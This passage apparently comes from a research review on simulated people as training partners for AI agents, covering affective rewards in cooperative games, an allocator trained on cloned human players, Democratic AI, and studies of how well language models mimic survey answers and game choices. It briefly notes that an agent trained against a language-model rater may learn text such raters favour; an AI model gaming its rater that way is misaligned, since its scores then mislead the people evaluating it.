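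The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. It trained in Overcooked and in a household game in which two players find objects and bring them to a given place. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, played the partners. The agent's reward had two parts:

- **Efficiency.** At the end of each game, the agent received a reward for how well the pair had done the task.
- **Affect.** At each step, it received one point for a valid answer, one point if it sent a message, and up to one point from a language model that knew the partner's profile and judged how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent had been.

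Training compared the agent's games with one another and made the choices from the better games more likely. A weight set how much the step-by-step rewards counted. The table averages results over the two roles the agent could play. Higher numbers are better except for steps. GPT-5.2 did not receive this training.

| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game: steps needed | 87.3 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
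| Household game: helpfulness | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Household game: trustfulness | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Household game: empathy | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Overcooked: score | 86.4 | 100.8 | 136.2 |
| Overcooked: helpfulness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Overcooked: trustfulness | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Overcooked: empathy | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

No people took part in producing these numbers. DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partners and also rated helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. The agent had trained for similar ratings, so some of the improvement may reflect text that language models tend to rate highly. The test was also close to the training, because the agent had practised in all five Overcooked kitchens and its training partners in the household game had slightly altered versions of the test profiles.

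To see what the personality profiles contributed, the researchers trained another agent through self-play without them. It became much more efficient, but its affective ratings fell sharply. It gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. An agent trained with the profiles but without the affective reward did the same, so the profiles alone were not enough to keep the agent talking to its partner.

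Fifteen people, with an average age of about 22, also played the household game with three versions of the agent: the untrained model, the fully trained one and one trained without the affective reward. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the untrained model. People rated the fully trained version highest for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy, and described the one trained without the affective reward as efficient but cold. This is evidence that the affective reward improved their experience. But nobody played with the agent trained without personalities, so the study can't show whether simulating different personalities made the agent a better partner.

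## Cloned players that trained a resource allocator

CollabBench tested its agents with only 15 people. For *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had 4,952 people play a game about a shared resource. They recorded people playing, fitted clones to the records, trained an agent with the clones and tested it with new people. They then added the new records and repeated the cycle. Their agent is an allocator that decides how much of the resource to offer each player, rather than a fellow player.

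### The game

The resource is a field that holds at most 200 flowers and starts full. In each round, the allocator offers some or all of the flowers to four players. Each player keeps part of the offer as earnings and returns the rest. The returned flowers increase by 40% and go back into the field. If the field runs out, it can't recover. Unlike at the lake, players can't take more than the allocator offers them.

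*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, a preprint of the study (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows a round in which four players get 50 flowers each and return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers grow to 58.8, so the field has lost more than two thirds of its flowers in one round. To keep it full, the players would have to return about 71% of what they receive. The group would then earn 57 flowers a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds, compared with 200 if everyone kept everything in the first round. But in any single round, each player earns more by returning less.

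The researchers wrote a family of simple allocation rules:

offer = m × field / 4 + (1 − m) × field × (own last return / everyone's last returns)

Everyone gets an equal offer at m = 1, while offers at m = 0 are proportional to what each player last returned. With 58.8 flowers left after the round above, the equal rule offers each player 14.7, and the proportional rule offers 19.6, 0, 0 and 39.2. A player with no offer has nothing to return, so the proportional rule permanently excludes anyone who returns nothing once. The equal rule never excludes anyone, but it doesn't reward players for returning more than the others.

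### From recorded games to a trained allocator

The clones learned from 537 games. People had played 303 of these under hand-written rules, including one that divided the flowers at random, and 234 under a prototype of the trained allocator.

Each clone was a neural network with a memory of the game so far. Its inputs were the four current offers, the four previous returns and the size of the field. It divided the possible returns, from nothing to everything, into ten equal ranges and gave a probability for each. As Koster and colleagues describe it, the clone then returned a random amount within the most likely range. A clone that gave the top range 60% and the bottom range 40% would therefore always return nearly everything, although many people in that situation would return almost nothing.

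The researchers kept four clones that earned a lot under the hand-written rules and little under the random rule. These were not necessarily the clones that best predicted people's behavior. All four had learned from the whole set of players, so they didn't represent four types of people.

The allocator trained only with these clones. It used the last offers and returns and the size of the field to set the share of flowers to offer each player and the share to hold back. Its reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds, with no bonus for equality.

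### The first test with people

In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The game lasted 40 rounds, though the players didn't know this in advance. The table includes the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. With four players, it ranges from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 0.75, when one player earns everything.

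| Rule | Group earnings | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | Low | About 0.1 | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the hand-written rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% |
| Trained allocator | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% |

The low inequality under the first two rules mostly reflects how little anyone earned. The survival figures are also easy to misread, because a game counted as lasting if even one player remained. None of the proportional games ended with all four players still active, whereas games under the equal and half-equal rules ended with either all four active or none.

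For the trained allocator, Koster and colleagues report that 65% of games lasted and that "55% of these" still had all four players. They may have meant 55% of all games, because 55% is exactly 22 of the 40 games but doesn't match any whole number out of the 26 that lasted. Read literally, the figure is about 36% of all games, not far above the 30% for the half-equal rule. The field did not last significantly longer under the allocator than under the proportional rule. The allocator's clearest advantage over that rule was that its groups earned more and shared their earnings more equally.

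### The rule it learned

The trained allocator divided the flowers more equally when the field was full and favoured players who returned more when the field was low. To check that it was responding to the size of the field, Koster and colleagues gave it false figures for the size in games with clones. When the figure was a tenth of the true size, its offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule. The allocator also excluded people only briefly, typically offering them nothing for one to five rounds and then making a generous offer that let them take part again.

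A neural network's policy is hard to explain to players, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that behaves similarly. It uses the formula above but lets m depend on the field:

m = (field / 200)^22

When the field is full, the rule divides all the flowers equally. At 190 flowers it divides 32% of them equally, at 180 10%, and at 150 0.2%. A player who returned nothing in the last round is therefore offered 50 flowers from a full field, 15 at 190, 4 at 180 and less than one at 150. Since players can only return whole flowers, a player offered less than one can't return any and is shut out. Players who are shut out stay out until the others have largely refilled the field, and the fuller it is, the more flowers they are offered when they rejoin. The researchers tried about a hundred exponents in games with the clones and chose the one that produced the highest earnings.

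The second experiment compared the proportional rule, the simpler rule and the trained allocator, with 40 groups each. Groups earned more with the simpler rule and the trained allocator than with the proportional rule, and earnings did not differ significantly between the simpler rule and the allocator. Simulations with the clones had predicted this similarity, although the clones had not been trained on games under the simpler rule. The simpler rule also produced the most equal earnings.

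### Retraining and two more experiments

By then, the researchers had data from 990 games. They fitted eight new clones to these games and used them to train a second allocator. In the third experiment, 80 groups played with this allocator and 80 with the simpler rule. The second allocator produced higher earnings (p < 0.05), but the simpler rule again produced more equal earnings.

It is hard to tell how much the retraining helped, because no experiment compared the first and second allocators directly. The first had tied with the simpler rule, but that experiment had half as many groups per rule and could have missed a small advantage. The researchers had also enlarged the neural networks, so the new data were not the only change.

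Players then rated the allocator on eight statements, such as "The manager's policy was fair". They rated the simpler rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. But the instructions had explained how the simpler rule worked and had given only the goal of the trained allocator, so the ratings may partly reflect the explanation.

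The fourth experiment tested whether the benefit would fade as people gained experience. Eighty groups played three games in a row, half with the second allocator and half with the proportional rule. Players under the proportional rule also learned from the instructions that the field would last if everyone kept 29% of each offer. Groups with the allocator still earned more in all three games. Their earnings rose between the first game and the third, while earnings under the proportional rule fell.

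### How well the clones predicted people

In the first experiment, games between clones closely matched human games in earnings, inequality, the number of active players and the round in which the field ran out. The clones also predicted the main results of the second experiment and, roughly, the trade-off between earnings and equality in the third. This is good evidence that clones can help researchers choose between allocation rules before trying them on people.

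However, the match is over whole games and doesn't show that a clone's returns follow any one person's from round to round. The first test was also easier than it might seem, because the clones had already learned from games under a prototype allocator.

When Koster and colleagues let the clones play for up to 1,000 rounds, games lasted an average of 271 rounds with the first allocator, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The human games lasted at most 40 rounds in the first three experiments and 27.5 on average in the fourth, so nobody knows whether people would sustain the field for hundreds of rounds. The clones could not predict that people would prefer the simpler rule, because they only returned flowers.

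These experiments also did not test whether the allocator needed human data. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained an allocator without any. Their simulated players belonged to overlapping groups and changed strategy based on payoffs. One of the two simpler rules they drew from the allocator also depends on how much of the resource is available. Researchers may therefore be able to discover this dependence without clones, but no human players tested the rules.

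### Democratic AI

An earlier paper, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), compared training with clones and training with self-interested players. It used a game in which four players receive coins each round. One gets 10, and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10. Players choose how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before a redistribution rule pays it out. Each group played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted on which to play again for money.

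The researchers trained a redistribution rule to win votes from simulated players. These players contributed as clones of people, but their votes came from a formula:

probability of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × d))

Here d is how much more the player received from the fund under A than under B, divided by the player's coins per round. A player who received one more round's worth of coins under A than under B would vote for A 80% of the time.

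Next, 2,508 people voted in comparisons between the trained rule and three others. The trained rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division and 60.8% against a rule that returned each person's own contribution plus growth. The third rule came closest. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows to 17.6, and this rule pays the richest player 2.5 and the others 5.0 each. The trained rule was similar, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 54.5% of votes against the third rule overall, but only 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

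To find out whether human data mattered, the researchers trained another rule with simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns. Of 736 people who tried both, 57.2% preferred the rule trained with clones. When players had unequal numbers of coins, the rule trained with self-interested players paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all players had the same number of coins, the rules did not reliably differ. The human data therefore seem to have helped mainly when the designer had to anticipate how people would respond to inequality.

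### When to collect new data

In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out a paradox in this approach. Researchers need good models of people to find a good rule, but they need people's responses to that rule to build the models. One way around this is to repeat the cycle of modelling people, finding a rule and collecting people's responses to it.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) turned the cycle into an algorithm in *HCMD-zero*, using the same kind of investment game. Each pass has three steps:

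1. New participants play twice under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers fit clones and a voting model to all the data so far.
3. The rule trains against a copy of itself to win the clones' votes.

The process stops when the third step no longer improves the rule. Both games in a pass use the same rule, so votes depend on chance differences in how people played, but the votes still show what kinds of outcome people prefer. The study took seven passes, with 1,656 people in 414 groups, and cost about $40,000. New participants preferred the final rule to a strong alternative.

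Balaguer and colleagues allowed 2,000 training updates in each intermediate pass and 10,000 in the last. More updates can improve the rule more, but they also put the clones in situations less like those in their data. A designer working on the field of flowers could likewise stop training early, collect some human games under the new allocator, and refit the clones before continuing.

Tacchetti and colleagues warn that when the cycle is repeated, people who know their behaviour will train the next allocator may try to influence it. For example, a player could return less than usual in the hope of getting a more generous allocator later, and the clones would learn from this as if it were ordinary play.

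### Measurements for a test of attitudes

The common-pool study and Democratic AI both fitted their simulated players to behaviour, not to stated attitudes. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the votes in Democratic AI as stated preferences, but the simulated votes depended only on payouts. In the common-pool study, people rated the allocator after playing. The game may have influenced their ratings, so the ratings can't show whether attitudes held beforehand would have predicted how the game went.

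To test whether attitudes help, researchers would have to survey players before the first round and link each player's answers to their moves. The SVO slider would measure concern for others. Separate questions could cover how much players expect others to return, which division they consider fair, and how they respond when someone takes advantage of them.

They would also need to record the same people under more than one rule. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players of another common-pool game a default amount to take. High defaults temporarily raised the average amount taken and low ones reduced it, also temporarily, but the effects depended on each player's inclinations. Attitudes may likewise affect how people react to a new allocator, as well as how generous they are on average.

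The researchers could then fit three sets of clones to the same games: one without the answers, one with them, and one with the answers shuffled between people. If the real answers improved predictions for new people more than the shuffled ones did, the attitudes would be adding information. Training an allocator with each set and testing all three allocators with new groups would show whether that information also improves allocation.

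If all 4,952 participants in the common-pool study had completed the slider, researchers would have had data on both attitudes and moves for about 15 times as many people as in the Centipede Game experiment.

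## Comparing simulated people with the answers and choices of real ones

In the field of flowers, games between clones ended much like human games, but nobody checked whether a clone returned what a particular player would have returned. Researchers can compare simulated and real people in at least five ways, and a simulation may do well in one comparison and badly in another.

| What researchers compare | The question at the lake |
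|---|---|
| One person's answers or choices | Does the simulated version of a player ask for what that player asks for? |
| The spread of a population | Do as many simulated players as real ones ask for 50 tons? |
| Links between answers | Are players who trust others also more generous, and by how much? |
| Reactions to a change | If the game starts with half as many fish, do catches fall by the same amount? |
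| Play over many rounds | What do players do after a neighbour overfishes, and for how long? |

Suppose half of all players ask for a catch of 10 tons and half ask for 50. A simulation that randomly assigns each player one of these requests with equal probability matches the population but correctly predicts only about half of the individuals. If instead 80% ask for 10 tons and 20% ask for 50, a simulation in which everyone asks for 10 tons correctly predicts 80% of individuals, but an agent trained with it would never meet a greedy partner.

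### The retest ceiling

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no simulation can be expected to match every answer. Researchers allow for this by asking the same people the same questions again, usually after a week or more. The rate at which people match their earlier answers is called the retest ceiling. A simulation with 70% accuracy does poorly if people match themselves 95% of the time, but well if they do so 75% of the time. A useful lower benchmark is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

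A simulation can exceed the ceiling set by a person's own consistency. Suppose a person answers "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always answers "agree" will match 80% of the time. It scores higher because it leaves out the person's inconsistency, which a realistic training partner should have.

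### Survey answers in the Stanford study

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 US adults one by one. They collected the data in 2024 and, in November 2026, published a new analysis that used the language model Claude Opus 5.5.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. It followed a script about the person's life, work, health, money and politics, and asked 82 follow-up questions on average. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They also played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

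The games were the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and both roles of a trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money, and the other receives three times that amount and decides how much to send back.

For each person, the model received one of five descriptions: demographic facts (age, gender, race, political ideology and party), a paragraph the person had written about themselves, their survey answers, their interview, or the last two together. When the model had to predict a survey answer, the prompt left that answer out. The researchers also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions, which left 150.

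| Description of the person | Survey answers correct | Personality correlation | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer or sample average) | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Survey and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

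On survey questions, predicting people's answers from their demographics was hardly better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. Using the survey and interview together closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and the retest ceiling, which is how well people's own earlier answers match the ones they give when asked again.

The personality correlations can make a model look better at predicting individuals than it is. Each one compares the pattern of a person's five traits, so a model can score well by predicting high ratings for everyone on the traits people typically rate highly in themselves. With demographics alone, the average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone. With the survey and interview, it fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people retook the test.

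Some of the gain came from survey answers that people had already given in other words during the interview. According to Claude Opus 5.5's labels for 200 of the interviews, people had stated about 10% of their survey answers and stated or implied 41%. For social and moral attitudes, they had stated or implied only 24%. A designer may not need the full two-hour interview. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

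### Choices in the games

In the games, richer descriptions did not improve predictions. None of the five descriptions predicted choices clearly better than the sample average did, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The researchers scaled each choice from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.29 in their $5 dictator game is $1.45.

People's own choices changed by 0.21 on average after two weeks, so there was little room for improvement on this measure. There was more room for improvement in matching the pattern of a person's choices across the five games. That pattern was stable in people, with an average correlation of 0.90 between the first session and the retest. Simulations given demographics reached 0.56, and those given the survey, the interview or both reached only 0.45 to 0.50.

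The interviews also contained little relevant information. No interviewee said how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases, and in 1% for the prisoner's dilemma. Three of the researchers later founded a company that develops simulations of people, so they had no commercial interest in finding that the method fails here.

### Eight distortions

A simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the population. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated people. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people closed when the prompt contained the survey and interview.

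| Distortion | Demographics | Survey and interview | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers (steps that answers would have to move) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
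| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension (share of variation it explains) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Attitudes too closely tied to ideology (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Experimental effects too large (multiple of the human effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The rows about links between answers matter to anyone who builds partners from several attitudes at once. If trust, generosity and patience occur together too often, the population will contain too few generous players who distrust others and too few selfish players who plan ahead.

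Hyper-rationality means choices are too close to the ones that would earn the most money. In all five games, a player who cared only about earnings would keep the money or defect. Real people often don't. Giving the model more information about them did not make its choices more like theirs.

The researchers tested separately for stereotyping. The demographic simulation gave the same answer as a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, and the same answer as the person 61% of the time. The simulation based on the survey and interview matched the no-information simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. In another test, simulations based on the self-written paragraphs agreed with a demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Those based on the survey and interview agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 points.

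*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* found similar problems with a much smaller language model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters. The study simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers. Across 15 questions, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution fell from 42% with demographics to 28% with survey answers. Both kinds of simulation still gave too few extreme answers.

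The simulations were also too good at arithmetic. One question asked how much €2,000 would be worth after two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the simulations based on demographics gave the correct answer, €2,420, while real people's answers varied. The survey-based simulations made more mistakes, but still fewer than real people did. Simulated players at the lake could also be unrealistically good at working out how many fish to leave.

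The study also repeated an analysis of why Americans save for retirement. Both kinds of simulation reproduced the finding that people save more if they think further ahead, tolerate more risk or know more about finance. Only the survey-based simulations reproduced any statistically significant interactions among these three factors, and some of those had the wrong size or direction.

Published statistics may be enough for a designer who only needs a realistic mix of attitudes. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on group-level survey results from about 40 countries. The model correctly predicted the direction of 84% of group differences on the kinds of opinion survey it had trained on, compared with 77% for a simple statistical model. Imam founded the company that sells the model and has not released the model's data or weights. A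 designer could use such a model to set the proportions of attitudes in a simulated population, but not to link one person's attitudes to that person's moves.

### Reactions to a change

In the five experiments of the Stanford study, participants saw different versions of a situation, such as a nurse harming patients deliberately or by accident. The simulations mostly ranked the five effects correctly, and simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92 when the prompt contained the survey and interview. But a typical simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the human one. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

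Weaker models often get the direction of an effect wrong as well. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mostly small or mid-sized models on 45 hypotheses from 12 human studies. It used hypotheses that later research had supported, either directly or by finding the same broader effect. Where the human study had found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Even when the direction was right, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

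In one study, people preferred a sure option when a choice was described in terms of gains and a risky one when it was described in terms of losses, but the simulated participants often preferred the sure option both times. In another, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves. The typical gap in the simulations was 0.63 points.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much they told the models. Adding demographics to a basic instruction to act as a participant slightly improved agreement with the human findings. Adding a life story improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11, which made no difference on average. A designer therefore can't assume that a richer description will make the reaction that matters in a game more like a real person's.

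*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* tested attitudes and behaviour separately. It scored twelve models on 30 tests from 15 human studies, with 100 as a perfect match, and the models averaged between 50 and 64. Larger and newer models did not reliably score higher. The average score was 66 on tests of attitudes and 56 on tests of behaviour, but the two use different formulas, so the scores are hard to compare.

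The behaviour formula also has a flaw. It starts from r, the simulated rate of a behaviour in the condition where people did it more, divided by the rate in the other condition. When r is between 1 and 100, the score out of 100 is:

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A simulation with no effect scores 50, and the median score of 51.5 corresponds to a behaviour that is only about 15% more common in one condition than in the other. The formula does not include the size of the human effect, so a larger simulated effect always scores higher, even if it greatly exaggerates the human one. Some configurations scored above 95, which requires a behaviour to be more than 63 times as common in one condition as in the other.

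The study's comparison of persona descriptions is more useful. Personas written for the specific situation gave the best average score on behaviour (59) but the worst on attitudes (54). Personas that described the person's general approach to security and privacy scored 72 on attitudes. On a survey question about whether people shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated people with situation-specific personas chose the highest answer, compared with 461 with the more general personas. Some of those with general personas explained that they had no shredder.

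### What fine-tuning changed

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions, along with their surveys and interviews. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 reached without such training. With only demographics to learn from, the model reached 62.2%.

Fine-tuning with the surveys and interviews also closed a median of 69% of the gap on the eight distortions, compared with 53.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 given the same information. But it did not reduce the distortion in the games, where the model went from being too selfish to contributing too much.

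The model reduced the average error in the games to 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. If six of ten people give away half their money and four give nothing, predicting the average, 30%, for everyone produces an average error of 0.24. Predicting 50% for everyone lowers the error to 0.20 but leaves no selfish players in the simulated population. A designer who chose a population by average error alone would pick the one in which everyone gives 50%.

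### Attitudes and behaviour

What people say can be a poor guide to what they do. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere visited about 250 hotels and restaurants across the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one turned them away. He later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90% of those that replied said no.

In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed studies of attitudes and behaviour and concluded that the correlation between the two was rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies that had measured attitudes first and behaviour later, and found a higher average correlation of 0.38.

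How well people's stated attitudes predict their behaviour depends a lot on how closely the question matches the behaviour. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed this in a 1979 study of whether women used the contraceptive pill over two years. Use of the pill had a correlation of 0.08 with women's general attitude to birth control and 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill during those two years.

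By this standard, the Stanford interviews were badly suited to predicting people's choices in the games, because they covered people's lives and politics but not how to divide $5 with a stranger. They were better suited to predicting answers to a survey that asks about similar subjects in a similar way.

Another reason, Park and colleagues suggest, is that an interview may show which values a person expresses but not how they act on them under different incentives. They cite research in which the chance to improve one's reputation increased generosity more among selfish people than among prosocial ones. Two people may therefore be equally generous in public, and describe themselves in the same way, but make different choices when nobody is watching. Park and colleagues propose adding measures of social value orientation (SVO) to find out who would be generous without a reputation to gain.

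### Why SVO profiles helped in the Centipede Game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* seems to support this proposal, because SVO profiles brought the models' play in both Centipede Games closer to people's. Richer descriptions failed in the Stanford games, but the two results are compatible for three reasons.

The Centipede study compared only population averages, so giving each participant someone else's profile would not have changed the error at all. That swap would have affected the error in the Stanford study, which compared each simulated person with the real one.

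The two studies also had different baselines. Without profiles, most of the models in the Centipede Games were further from human play than a player choosing at random, so there was a lot to correct. In the Stanford study, the demographic simulation already predicted choices about as well as the sample average.

Finally, dividing points on the slider resembles playing a game much more than telling a life story does. The Centipede prompts also explicitly linked the SVO score to behaviour, while the Stanford interviews contained no such direct guidance about money.

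Testing the Centipede simulations person by person would be harder because, as Saponara and colleagues point out, a game gives full information only about the player who ends it. If the first player takes the money at once, nobody learns what the second player would have done. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking every participant in advance what they would do at each turn. The models were questioned this way.

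Adding SVO to the Stanford simulations would probably help only a little. The reviews of SVO found that it had a correlation of about 0.30 with cooperation, which would reduce the spread of prediction errors by about 5%. If the average error shrank in proportion, SVO would at best lower it from 0.28 to about 0.27. Even a correlation of 0.40, the highest Thielmann and colleagues found for any type of game, would lower it only to about 0.26, well above the retest figure of 0.21. The slider could still be worth a few minutes of a participant's time, since the two-hour interview produced no improvement.

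### Play over several rounds

The Stanford games were single decisions, so they can't show how simulated people respond to one another over time. Human data suggest that these responses may matter more than SVO in some games. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played five rounds of a game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If the group's contributions averaged at least six tokens per player, everyone kept the tokens they had left. Otherwise, they had an 80% chance of losing them.

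Players' SVO category had only a marginal and uncertain effect on how much they contributed, while their earlier contributions and the results of earlier rounds generally influenced their next contributions. The SVO test was coarse, and the two categories that occurred were very unequal in size, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The rules also give selfish people a reason to contribute. If the other four players give six tokens each, a fifth player who gives six keeps four. If the fifth player gives nothing, they have a 20% chance of keeping ten, or an average of two.

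Some players also talked to an AI assistant that tried to change their contribution. Among cooperative players, average contributions differed from those of players without an assistant only when the assistant argued for selfishness. Among individualistic players, an assistant that argued for cooperation and adapted its arguments to the player's SVO category raised contributions. Attitudes may therefore affect how people respond to others even when they predict little about how much people give. Researchers could check this in a simulation by putting simulated and real players through the same event, such as a round in which the group narrowly misses its target, and comparing what players with different attitudes do next.

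## Judging simulated people by the agents they train

Researchers can compare how simulated and real players respond to the same near miss without training an agent. Such comparisons measure fidelity, which is how closely simulated behaviour matches human behaviour. A designer choosing a training partner also needs to know its training value, which is how well an agent trained with it later performs with real people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict in text how an environment will respond to an agent. It counts simulated users among these models and treats accuracy and usefulness to the agent as separate things to measure.

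In symbols, the training value of a simulated population M is:

V(M) = R(π_M, real people)

Here π_M is the policy a learner reaches by training with M, and R is the average reward it then earns. The value also depends on the learner. A short training run, for instance, may favour a population that exposes the learner to important situations early.

An inaccurate population can still train an agent well enough, as in the earlier example where any cooperation rate above 40% led the agent to the right choice. An accurate population can also give an agent too little practice with rare behavior. Suppose 1% of real players empty the lake whenever they can. An agent that plays 1,000 games with four randomly drawn partners would meet such a player in about 39 of them. If the simulation raised the share to 10%, the agent would meet one in about 344 games. It would get much more practice with greedy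 players, but it might also become too cautious with everyone else.

### Assistants that differed only in the simulated user

A user's replies determine what an AI assistant has to deal with next, so a simulated user is a training partner in the same sense as a simulated fisher. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants from the same small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same algorithm and reward, changing only the simulated user. The simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as making a text more concise. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that knew the goal scored the assistant's work from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

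The researchers made four simulated users from one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For three, they told the model to play a user. The first wrote all of the user's messages, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third followed a short persona description. For the fourth, they used behavioural cloning, fine-tuning the model on users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

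The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| Simulated user during training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55% | 51% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 60% | – |
| Role-play with personas | 61% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% | 58% |

For the last column, 283 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two assistants. They saw the two replies side by side, without knowing which assistant wrote which, and chose the better one. The conversation then continued from that reply, for at least five turns. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained one, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user clearly beat the untrained one, and won 57%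 of its comparisons with the assistant trained with plain role-play.

In simulation, role-play training raised the assistant's score with its own training partner from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point scale. But when the fine-tuned model played the user, the same assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant that had trained with that model. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-playing user, a partner it had not trained with. Testing the assistants with each other's partners would have revealed the problem before any person took part.

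Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable. Real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so an assistant that has practised only with orderly users soon faces unfamiliar conversations. Consistent with this, an assistant trained with role-play fell further behind as the conversation went on when the fine-tuned model played the user.

WildBench, the other test in the table, consists of 1,024 real conversations that the WildChat release left out. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements. One assistant beats another when its reply meets more requirements. Assistants trained with the more elaborate role-playing users did better than the one trained with plain role-play, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.5% of its comparisons with the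 one trained with personas. The assistants trained with personas and with real opening messages were almost level (51% to 49%), so it isn't clear that the personas helped more than the opening messages.

The personas were conversational styles, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers", which the researchers drew at random for each conversation. The styles changed how the simulated user talked but not what the user valued or believed, and they didn't come from a survey. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether stated attitudes are useful for training. Also, none of the 283 people used the assistant trained with personas.

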